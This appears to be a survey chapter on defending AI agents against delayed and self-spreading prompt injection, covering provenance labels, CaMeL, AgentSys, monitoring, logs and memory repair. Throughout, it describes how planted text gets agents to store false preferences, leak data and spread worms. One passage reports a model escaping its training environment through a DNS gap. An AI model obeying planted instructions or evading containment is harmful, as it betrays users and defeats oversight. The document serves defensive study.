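The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain how a program uses the combined label to check, before a consequential action such as a payment, that the agent decided on the action while its input was still trusted. A separate label can record who may read a text. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, so a misled agent can't send the summary to a stranger.

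Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but it is hard to tell which sentence in a model's input influenced which sentence in its output. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that labels marking text as untrusted can therefore get lost when a model paraphrases or combines texts, but that treating everything derived from outside text as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

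Labels disappear most easily in saved notes. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small open models condense hostile outside text into notes. In one set of tests, 96% to 100% of the notes presented that text as the user's own history, an established procedure or something similar. The instructions asked for helpful notes but did not mention sources. The office's mail assistant made the same mistake when it recorded a preference the firm had never expressed.

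Xu and colleagues keep the label outside the note, in a record that the model can't edit. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source. Their program checks this record before a tool runs, so writing "user confirmed" in the note doesn't give a claim more authority.

### The forbidden sequence

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, published in May 2026, Zha and Wang build a defence called RTW-A around one sequence of events:

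W^τ(f, t_w) ≺ R^↑(f, t_r) ≺ A^H(t_a)

Here f is a carrier, such as a file or a memory, and ≺ means "comes before". The sequence has three steps, which can be weeks apart:

- A tainted write, W^τ, puts text into the carrier at time t_w. The text comes from an outsider or from an agent that has read an outsider's text.
- An exposed read, R^↑, brings the contents back at time t_r to a place where they can influence a model or another component that makes decisions.
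- A high-risk action, A^H, follows at time t_a. It is anything that could store, run or pass on the tainted text, such as changing trusted memory, running a command or messaging another agent.

A local program may also check a file and return only an error code or the word "valid". This is an opaque read, and the defence allows it because none of the file's text reaches the model.

After an exposed read of untrusted text, the agent counts as contaminated until something outside the model clears it. Zha and Wang apply this rule even if the text had no effect on the agent, because no procedure can determine in every case whether it did.

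Ordinary permissions can't express this sequence, because each step may be allowed on its own. To show this, Zha and Wang tried their attack under different permission settings on an agent in an open-source program they call Framework A.

| Permissions | Planted text stored | Planted text spread |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes |
| No messaging | Yes | No |
| No file writing | No | Yes |
| Minimal | No | No |

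Only the minimal setting stopped both storage and spread, but it also prevented the agent's normal work. Each of the two middle settings stopped one of the two, which may be enough for some agents, such as one that never needs to send messages. The paper doesn't report the number of trials.

### Four places to break the chain

RTW-A has four layers, each for a different kind of text:

- **Fixed configuration**, such as the agent's identity and safety rules. The agent can't change these files while it is running, and administrators update them through a separate, signed channel. This should block worms such as AgentWorm, which saved itself in an agent's main configuration file.
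- **Working files.** The agent can write to them, but the program labels any file that receives tainted text. It then refuses to load the file into an agent that can still take high-risk actions.
- **Long-term memory.** The agent's notes go into a candidate store that no session loads automatically. Software promotes a note to trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source and scope, carries limited authority and will expire. The model can propose a note but can't approve it.
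- **New outside text**, such as an email or a web page. The agent can read it, but afterwards the program blocks high-risk actions or asks a person to approve them.

Zha and Wang then prove that if the defence works as designed, no attacker's text can complete the forbidden sequence, however many agents and files it passes through. The proof covers two cases.

In one case, the untrusted text comes back from storage. Something must have written it to a carrier before the program tries to load it. The program checks every load for an earlier tainted write, so it finds this one and refuses to load the text. Copying the text through several files doesn't help the attacker, because the last file also has a tainted write before the load.

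In the other case, the text arrives from outside for the first time, so there is no earlier write to find. The program lets the agent read it, marks the agent as contaminated and blocks every high-risk action. It also labels whatever the agent writes in the meantime as untrusted, which prevents the text from coming back later through a file.

### From Monday's brochure to Tuesday's mail

Suppose the office's assistants ran under RTW-A. On Monday afternoon, the employee asks the mail assistant to summarise the caterer's brochure. The program marks the assistant as contaminated as soon as it loads the brochure. The assistant can still write the summary, which is a low-risk task.

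The assistant then tries to record the firm's supposed preference in the shared notes. The program blocks this as a high-risk action because other assistants read those notes. The preference can go only into the candidate store. It fails the test for promotion because it is a free-form rule about future orders, and because the firm hasn't approved suppliers' brochures as a source for its own preferences.

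The assistant also adds the caterer to an ordinary to-do file. The program allows this but labels the file.

At seven on Tuesday morning, a scheduled turn starts with an empty context, so the assistant can send messages again. It loads its configuration and trusted memory, neither of which mentions the caterer. When it tries to open the to-do file, the program finds Monday's tainted write and blocks the read, so the attack fails even though nobody noticed it.

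The first message in the overnight mail then contaminates the assistant again. It can still sort and summarise the rest, but it needs approval to answer a customer or to tell the events assistant that a guest has cancelled. If the to-do file also contains a reminder to pay the florist, the assistant can no longer read it. Reading a single web page puts an agent in the same position, and most of a mail assistant's job is reading text from outsiders.

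### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem assumes that the program controls every exposed read and every high-risk action, and that labels persist between sessions and stay with a file when someone renames it. It also assumes that the system starts clean and that the model can never remove a label. One unmonitored route is enough to break the guarantee. For instance, if an agent can reach the disk directly, the operating system must also enforce the rules.

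These conditions are hard to meet. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) prove a similar result, under seven conditions, for planted text that takes effect through a scheduled job. Their published software covers five of the ten points where the design needs a check, and they have not yet tested it in experiments.

There is also a gap between the rule that Zha and Wang use in their proof and the one their program enforces. The strict rule looks at the history, or trace, of each file. It requires the order

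(R^↑)* W*

which means any number of exposed reads, then any number of tainted writes, and no exposed reads after that. The program's rule is looser:

tainted file + exposed read + high-risk abilities → refuse

An agent that has given up its high-risk abilities can therefore read the file after a tainted write, which the strict rule forbids. This contradicts Zha and Wang's claim that the looser rule prevents every trace that would break the strict one. The looser rule is more useful, since a restricted assistant could at least summarise the to-do file. The attack should still fail, but when the agent attempts the action rather than when it reads the file, so the proof would need to cover this case separately.

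Human approval creates another gap. In the proof, the program always blocks a contaminated agent's high-risk actions, but in the design it may request a person's approval instead. An employee who approves the wrong request completes the sequence.

There is little experimental evidence for the defence. Zha and Wang attacked three programs but tested the defence in only one, Framework A, and only against their own attacks. They report that it stopped all of them without disrupting legitimate work, but give no figures for the tasks they tried. They also withheld their measurements of delay until the programs' developers had finished responding to the findings.

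*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives some idea of how much work such a broad rule might block. Ouyang and Hou wrote 13 test cases in which an agent's input contained both trusted information and outside text, such as a genuine bill and a stranger's note. Under a simple rule that treated the whole input as untrusted, the agent completed none of them. With MemLineage it completed nine, because MemLineage checked where each detail of an action, such as the payee, came from. The simple rule stood in for this type of defence, so the result doesn't measure RTW-A itself.

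Finer tracking makes it easier to lose a label. MemLineage can have a model estimate how strongly each source influenced a new note, and it passes on the untrusted label only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting. By the fifth version it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.216, so with a threshold of 0.3 the label is dropped and the attacker's text looks trusted. A low threshold prevents this but brings back much of the over-blocking that finer tracking was meant to avoid.

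### CaMeL: plan first, read later

RTW-A lets an agent read untrusted text and then restricts the agent. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, never shows the text to the part of the agent that makes decisions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's three components. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

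If the employee asks CaMeL to summarise the brochure and email the summary to Anna, the privileged model writes those steps as a short program before CaMeL opens the brochure. The caterer's line may get into the summary, but it can't add a step that changes the shared notes.

The drawback is that some jobs can't be planned in advance. "Do whatever this email asks" is an extreme case, but an agent may also discover halfway through an ordinary task that it needs another tool. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that most of CaMeL's failures on harmless tasks came from committing to a plan too early. If the plan includes a choice, untrusted text can also influence which branch the agent follows.

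### AgentSys: discard the raw text

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep the agent flexible. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in the fields, and the system then discards the worker and the rest of the text. If the worker tries to call a tool that could change something, another model checks the call against the user's request without seeing the raw text. If that model rejects the call, the system removes passages that look like instructions and the worker tries again.

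Wen and colleagues chose this design because hostile text gets several chances to work while it stays in an agent's input. They found that when undefended agents did tasks with four tool calls, attacks that began in the first result succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% for the second and 6% for the third.

They then compared defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

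| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of cost. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and CaMeL used more than seven times as many. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such overheads make many of these methods impractical for agents that must respond quickly.

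AgentSys looks clearly better on these figures, but it offers a weaker kind of protection, because a text field can still contain an instruction. If the office's main agent asked for a field called "summary", the caterer's line could arrive in it. When Wen and colleagues used an automated attacker that kept revising its text, 2.1% of attacks succeeded overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. Isolation provided most of the protection, since removing both the checking model and the clean-up step raised the success rate of the standard attacks only to 2.2%. But without those two parts, the agent completed 56.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 64.4% with them.

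CaMeL's 30% depends heavily on the model, because a weak model writes poor plans. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance on the same benchmark as comparable to an undefended agent's. CaMeL has also had less adversarial testing than its score of 0% might suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested another defence enforced outside the model, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. CaMeL has not yet undergone the same test.

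Neither system directly addresses an instruction that takes effect weeks after the agent reads it. AgentSys keeps raw text out of the agent's working context, but a field that the main agent saves in its notes has no label when the agent reads it again. Xu and colleagues similarly write that CaMeL's labels apply to the current task and were not designed to persist in a summary saved for a later one.

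### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL was also designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that its protection can fail in a team even when every agent uses it. They built a team of three agents running GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained a hostile instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

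The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and did not follow the line. It then put the summary, including the line, into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's words. It planned an extra email and sent the details to the attacker, even though all three agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove it is possible in any team where agents delegate tasks and at least one tool returns untrusted text, provided the agents can pass results on in the usual ways.

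Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the receiving agent's planner never sees the values. In tests with five models and 949 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

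The defenses reduced task completion less with better models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for those two. A company using a current model would therefore probably lose less than Wen and colleagues measured with GPT-4o-mini.

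Multi-CaMeL works only for teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes orders from one other agent and starts each job with no memory of earlier ones. The office's assistants share a file of notes and keep their own memories, so the proof does not cover them. Because of a flaw inherited from CaMeL, the current interpreter can also miss cases in which untrusted text affects a value indirectly, by determining which branch of a plan runs.

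### Counting approvals instead of failures

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with undefended agents make these defences look worse than they are. Companies rarely let an agent act without checks, and many products require approval before every consequential action. A fairer test would count how many of those approvals the labels can make unnecessary.

Microsoft's *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces a system called FIDES and tests it on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner, but unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner choose to read the text and accept restrictions afterwards. Its successor, Prudentia, also tells the planner the rules, so that the planner can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily.

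| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question and the agent does all ten. But endorsement makes the whole text trusted. An employee who endorsed the caterer's brochure for its menu and prices would also endorse the line on the last page. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would catch every attack, so their results don't measure this risk.

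### What labels cost over sixty sessions

Most of these benchmarks cover single tasks. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested labels on delayed attacks, using a simulated back-office assistant over 60 sessions. The assistant received outside documents containing 150 planted items per model, such as false bank details for a supplier. Requests that depended on these items arrived as many as 40 sessions later.

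Motwani compared an undefended agent with two agents whose untrusted memories were labeled. In one, the model could see the labels but could still act on those memories. In the other, software enforced the labels and asked the user before the agent acted on an untrusted memory. The table shows how often planted items later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
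|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted memory available and used one of them, it always chose the trusted one. When only an untrusted memory was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used it for an action, while Llama did so in 347 of 349 cases. Relying on visible labels alone is risky because a company may not know how its model treats untrusted memories, and an update could change that behavior.

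The simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When Motwani raised this to one in two, the success rate with enforced labels rose to 15% for Llama and 4% for Terra, and stayed below 1% for the other four models. Those four rarely tried to act on an untrusted memory, so the user had few bad requests to approve.

With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% to 86% for all six models. The result was the same for each model because it depended on the workload, which included fifteen legitimate facts from outside, such as a supplier's real account number. Each fact required one exchange with the user when an action first depended on it, which made 15 exchanges in 105 requests, or 14%. The software then stored the answer as the user's own statement and didn't ask again. The number of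 exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, and an assistant that keeps dealing with the same suppliers should need to ask less often over time.

Showing labels without enforcing them was more annoying for users of the careful models. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without involving the user. Every five sessions, the memory program merged notes on the same subject. When it merged a user's answer with an untrusted note, the answer was labeled untrusted too, so the agent asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 were about something the user had already told it. Under enforcement, the software prevented these repeated questions by keeping trusted and untrusted notes apart.

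Untrusted notes also expired after 20 sessions. This limits how long a planted instruction can wait, but some legitimate facts disappeared too. With enforcement, agents couldn't find the detail they needed in 1% to 7% of requests, though in some of these cases they had never saved it.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer. A real employee might check a supplier's new account number against the email it came from, and so confirm a false one.

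## Training, detection and clean-up

Labels such as those in RTW-A protect an agent even if nobody detects the attack. Companies also use defences that must detect an attack to work, such as models trained to ignore hostile instructions and monitors that raise an alarm. These are easier to add to an existing product, but some attacks will get past them, and then somebody has to stop the agents and remove the planted text.

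### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, the automated attacker that produced the self-copying injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) explains how the company built it. GPT-Red played against a group of defending models in realistic scenarios. In each one, it controlled a single piece of text, such as an email, a banner on a web page or a tool's output, and earned a reward when that text made a defender fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and also finishing the user's task, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

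OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on scenarios outside its training, in a copy of an arena that other researchers had built for testing indirect injection. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI doesn't say how long each side worked or how many attempts each side made, so part of the gap may come from GPT-Red trying more often rather than from better attacks. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because a real attacker can also leave a program running.

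GPT-Red also successfully attacked a working product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation first. The attack made the vending agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best model OpenAI had released four months earlier. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it 0.05% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no sign that the model was simply refusing more often.

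These are large improvements, but they mostly concern direct injection, whereas delayed attacks start with indirect injection. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% against indirect injection on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, which could still leave a few failures in every hundred attacks. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance only to the attacker that the model trained against, and an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

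OpenAI reports no test of whether the training helps when an agent saves planted text, rereads it weeks later in its own notes, or receives it from another agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* provides a little outside evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna, which belongs to the same generation as Sol, took far more effort to attack than the older GPT-OSS-120B, although a planted goal still spread widely in the end. The training may have made attacks harder, but OpenAI gives no separate figures for Luna, and Luna and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many other ways.

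### A one-paragraph warning

A much easier way to help a model recognise an attack is to tell it what to look for. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to the personality file of agents in their virus chain. In it, they warned that some agents carried self-spreading ideas, and told each agent not to comply if someone asked it to do something and pass it on. They used their first version of the paragraph.

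The warning almost completely stopped the four texts that called for an action, such as deleting files. In many cases, the protected agent also persuaded the compromised one to remove the planted text from its own personality file.

The researchers then searched for new texts that could get past the warning. They tried more than 150 over 15 generations, and the program that wrote each new version could read the conversations in which earlier versions had failed. None of the texts travelled beyond one hop. Occasionally an agent agreed to carry out the action but then refused to tell anyone else.

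The researchers say the warning worked because every text they managed to spread had to ask openly for copies of itself, and the warning described exactly that request. This is a good reason to expect the defence to work on other texts of the same kind, although the search used only Claude Haiku 4.5 and none of the known techniques for getting a model to ignore its system prompt. Nobody has yet reported trying the warning on assistants that share documents.

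The warning probably wouldn't stop the caterer's line, because the line contained no request to pass it on. The office's assistants repeated it because it looked useful for planning a lunch. The warning might also interfere with ordinary work. The agents in the virus chain had no real news to relay, whereas an office assistant often gets requests like "The meeting is now at three, so update the calendar and tell the others." The experiment doesn't show how often a warned agent would refuse such requests.

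### Screening what agents save

A company can also have another program check each note before the agent saves it to memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a cheap version of this using Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text for a yes-or-no question. The researchers gave Jev an assistant's whole list of memories and treated a probability of at least 0.5 as an alarm.

The researchers first asked whether the list showed signs of prompt injection. Jev caught every list from the main attack, but it also flagged every harmless list that contained an instruction, such as a user's rule to confirm the total before ordering. The researchers then asked instead whether any instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user.

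| Memory lists | Number | Flagged with the general question | Flagged with the question about source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the main attack | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Same goal, written in other styles | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Ordinary facts about the user | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary facts plus a legitimate instruction | 24 | 24 | 4 |

The four remaining false alarms came from routine instructions about data, such as one to archive chat logs every week. An attacker who wanted the logs might write a similar instruction.

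The test is much weaker against lists that contain a false belief but no instruction. The researchers tried five of these, and with the general question Jev caught only one. Since a planted text needs an instruction to spread, the check should still slow an outbreak. It would do much less for a user whose assistant has quietly saved a false preference, as happened in the office. Dash and colleagues found the same weakness in older detectors.

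The researchers ran the classifier on lists from completed simulations. The results therefore show that it can recognise the text, but not how far an attack would have spread if the software had blocked those notes.

Jev also flagged 14 lists that the study's main judge had marked as clean, and all 14 contained the whole attack. The judge missed them because it was looking for text an assistant had just written, and this text was left over from an earlier session. A company that checks only new entries would miss an old infection in the same way.

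Detectors generally do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a change of writing style alone lowered the classifier's scores.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Four false alarms in 24 may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on how many of the notes are hostile. If a share π of memory updates contain planted text, and a detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

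share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a company checks 10,000 updates, and a tenth of the harmless ones contain a legitimate instruction. Assume that the classifier catches every planted text, never flags an ordinary fact, and flags 4 of every 24 legitimate instructions. It would then wrongly flag about 1.7% of all harmless updates (1/10 × 4/24).

| Planted texts in 10,000 updates | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
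|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 165 | 38% |
| 10 | 10 | 167 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 167 | 0.6% |

In the last row, an employee would have to go through about 168 alarms to find the one attack. Most people would probably be dismissing alarms unread by then.

The real figures could be better or worse than these. With only 24 cases, the true false-alarm rate for instructions could easily be half or double the measured one, and the researchers chose those cases because they were hard. The detector raised no false alarms on 104 lists of ordinary facts, but it could still raise them on other lists. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.8% of such lists would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 104, and in the example it would add about 250 false alarms.

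Attacks may also be much rarer than one in 10,000. Nakibly and Babo found one hidden attack in about 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one item in 10,000 would raise about 330 false alarms for each real attack. The rate may be different for memories, but a company with few attacks should expect nearly all of its alarms to be false.

A company can improve these odds by checking fewer harmless notes. If its software records where notes come from, it can run the classifier only on those that an agent saved after reading outside text. Suppose one in five of the legitimate instructions in the example were saved this way. With ten planted texts, false alarms fall from 167 to 33, and nearly a quarter of all alarms are real.

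The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm does. If it blocks the note, the user's rule about archiving is lost, perhaps without the user noticing. If it interrupts the user, it adds to the prompts that people already click through. A false alarm does less harm if the software saves the note but labels it untrusted until someone has looked at it.

### Watching traffic between agents

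A monitor with access to many agents' messages can compare what each agent received with what it later sent. If a distinctive passage passes from one agent to a second and then a third, the monitor can raise an alarm even if the passage looks harmless by itself. Checking only one agent's memory can't reveal whether the same passage is appearing in others.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did something like this after the fact, with posts collected from Moltbook up to March 2026. They began with 1.4 million posts and removed about half, which belonged to a spam campaign for a digital token. They searched the remaining 700,000 for phrases typical of attempts to spread a message or override an agent's instructions, which left about 35,000. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick out roughly 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors. Filtering first keeps the cost down, because the expensive model processes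 only 5% of the 700,000 posts.

The researchers then looked for copies by searching for posts with the same links or unusual names, the same run of ten words, or a similar meaning. These searches found groups of posts that looked like outbreaks.

The timing of the copies indicated that they spread little between agents. In the clearest case, a post asked agents to write in a particular forum, remember the rule and append the whole invitation to their future posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, produced most of the copies at the same steady rate. Some other agents repeated the invitation, but the copies stopped soon after the seven accounts did. A monitor that only counted copies would have reported a spreading attack, even though nearly all of the posts came from the source.

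The keyword search finds texts that contain an open request to spread them, so it would miss one that agents repeat because they find it useful. The search also relied on Moltbook keeping every post in one public place. When agents at two companies exchange messages over A2A, each company sees only its own side. If assistants never message one another and only their users share files, there are no messages to monitor, and the company has to compare documents instead.

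Agents also often repeat harmless text, such as an address, a price or a standard disclaimer. A useful monitor would need a list of text that agents are expected to repeat, and a line that an attacker added to a company template could end up on that list.

### Logs that link an action to its source

An alarm can flag a strange order, but to find out where it came from, investigators need a log that connects it to the notes and messages the agent had read. In the office, the log would lead from the sandwich order to the events assistant's message, then to the shared note, and then to the brochure. Investigators could also follow the log forward from the brochure to find everything else it influenced, which they need to know for the clean-up.

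*MemSecBench*, published in July 2026, gives an idea of what such a log must contain. It follows 310 planted texts through 24 set-ups, which combine two agent programs (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models. At each stage, the evaluators require evidence from the system's records and don't accept an agent's own statement that it has saved or deleted something.

In one case, an attacker plants a rule that a smart-home assistant should share details of the locks, cameras and network with an after-sales group without asking again. The records from one set-up include the number of the database row that holds the rule. They also show that two later searches returned this row, that the agent referred to it when deciding what to share, and that the data was delivered to a simulated outside service. An investigator could trace the leak to that row and delete it.

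The records also show that attacks failed most often between recall and adoption. On average, agents recalled the planted text in 76.1% of cases but adopted it in only 53.7%. It therefore seems sensible to add another check right after an agent recalls a note, because an agent that has adopted the text usually goes on to do the harm.

A real investigation would be harder than the evaluation, because the evaluators knew what the planted text meant and where to look. Even so, the model that judged most of the evidence agreed with human reviewers on only about 91% of a sample of 500 records. Someone investigating a strange order has to consider every item in the agent's input. If each item came from a session whose input held 20 other items, going back three steps could produce up to 20³ = 8,000 candidates. Searching them for words related to the order would shorten the list, unless an agent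 had reworded the text.

Even a complete log shows only that the agent read the note before it acted, and the agent might have chosen the same caterer without it. The log also contains much of what the agents read, including private mail, so a company has to protect it and decide how long to keep it. In the office example, if the firm had deleted log entries after 30 days, the brochure would no longer have been in the log.

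### Stopping and isolating agents

Once a company knows that something is wrong, it needs a reliable way to stop the agents. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped from a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch failed.

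In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. Once someone or something decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, model output also stops. A fault can interrupt a lot of research, but it shouldn't leave agents running with no way to stop them.

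The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to use the switch. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own agents. Better monitoring might have shortened that time, but a faster switch would have made almost no difference. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools.

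Control Room also covers one company's research computers. A firm that uses assistants from several suppliers can't shut them all down at once. It has to pause each assistant, cancel the scheduled jobs that would restart it and withdraw its credentials.

Stopping everything is expensive, so a company may prefer to isolate only the agents it suspects. It then has to block both their harmful actions and the routes by which they spread text. The AgentWorm experiments showed that an agent that can't run the attacker's commands may still pass the text on. An isolated assistant should therefore lose the ability to send messages and write to shared files, though it could still answer its own user's questions.

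### Repairing a poisoned memory

The simplest way to clean an agent's memory is to delete all of it, but this also erases the user's legitimate preferences. *MemSecBench* tests whether agents can be more selective. After a successful poisoning, the agent receives a neutral memory-repair request that doesn't identify the planted text. A repair succeeds only if the harmful meaning is gone and every required legitimate memory survives.

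| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Planted text removed, legitimate memories kept | 56.1% |
| Planted text removed, some legitimate memories lost | 30.2% |
| Planted text still there, legitimate memories kept | 6.4% |
| Planted text still there, some legitimate memories lost | 7.3% |

Agents removed the planted text in 86.3% of cases, but they also deleted memories they were required to keep. Losing even one required memory counts as a failure. This standard is strict, but a user who discovered months later that the assistant had forgotten an allergy would probably agree with it.

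The results depended heavily on the combination of software. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, OpenClaw's repairs succeeded in 93% of cases and Hermes's in 24%. This difference is too large to dismiss, although smaller ones mean little because the evaluators ran each case only once per set-up.

A system that is easy to repair isn't necessarily hard to attack. When OpenClaw ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, replacing its own memory with A-MEM reduced the success rate of attacks only from 59.0% to 56.5%, but raised the success rate of repairs from 46.3% to 87.6%. A comparison based only on resistance to attack would have missed the much larger improvement in repair.

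Clean-up would be easier if each note were stored with a record of its source. An administrator could then delete the notes that came from the brochure and keep the rest, without asking the compromised agent to judge its own memories. A company without such records can restore a backup from before the attack, if it knows the date, but it loses everything the agent has learned since.

### Why a clean agent gets compromised again

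*Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that resetting memory doesn't end an outbreak while infected documents are still in use. Suppose the office clears the mail assistant's memory on Monday. On Tuesday, an employee asks the assistant to update the events guide, which still contains the caterer's line. The assistant reads the line, saves it and is infected again.

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly this could happen, although the researchers didn't make the calculation. At the lowest rates for any model, 18% of the documents that clean assistants read contained the attacker's goal, and assistants adopted it after 69% of those readings. The chance of compromise is then 0.18 × 0.69 = 0.124 per document. After five documents, it is

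1 − (1 − 0.124)⁵ = 0.48

so about half of the cleaned assistants would be compromised again. This assumes that the readings are independent and that the documents stay as they were. Even so, it suggests that a reset could lose much of its effect within days in a busy office.

Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once a sizeable part of a network carries a self-spreading text, its operators may have to reset most of the compromised agents at once, because any that remain can pass it back to the cleaned ones. They suggest that an administrator could add a warning like the one they tested, as a kind of vaccine, before switching the cleaned agents back on.

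The office should therefore first stop the assistants from sending messages and writing to shared files. It can then withdraw the brochure and every document that repeats its line, clean the shared notes and all three memories, and only afterwards let the assistants work together again. If it cleans one assistant at a time while the others keep running, it may never finish.

The office can withdraw a document without destroying it. People still need the events guide, so the office can remove the line and issue a new version. It should keep a copy of the old version where no agent can read it, because investigators may need the exact wording to search for other copies.

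The office won't be able to remove some copies. The partner firm has the old guide in its own mail, and its assistant may have saved the line weeks ago. The office can send a corrected version and explain what to look for, but it can't clean the memory of another company's assistant. If the partner does nothing, its next document may bring the line back.
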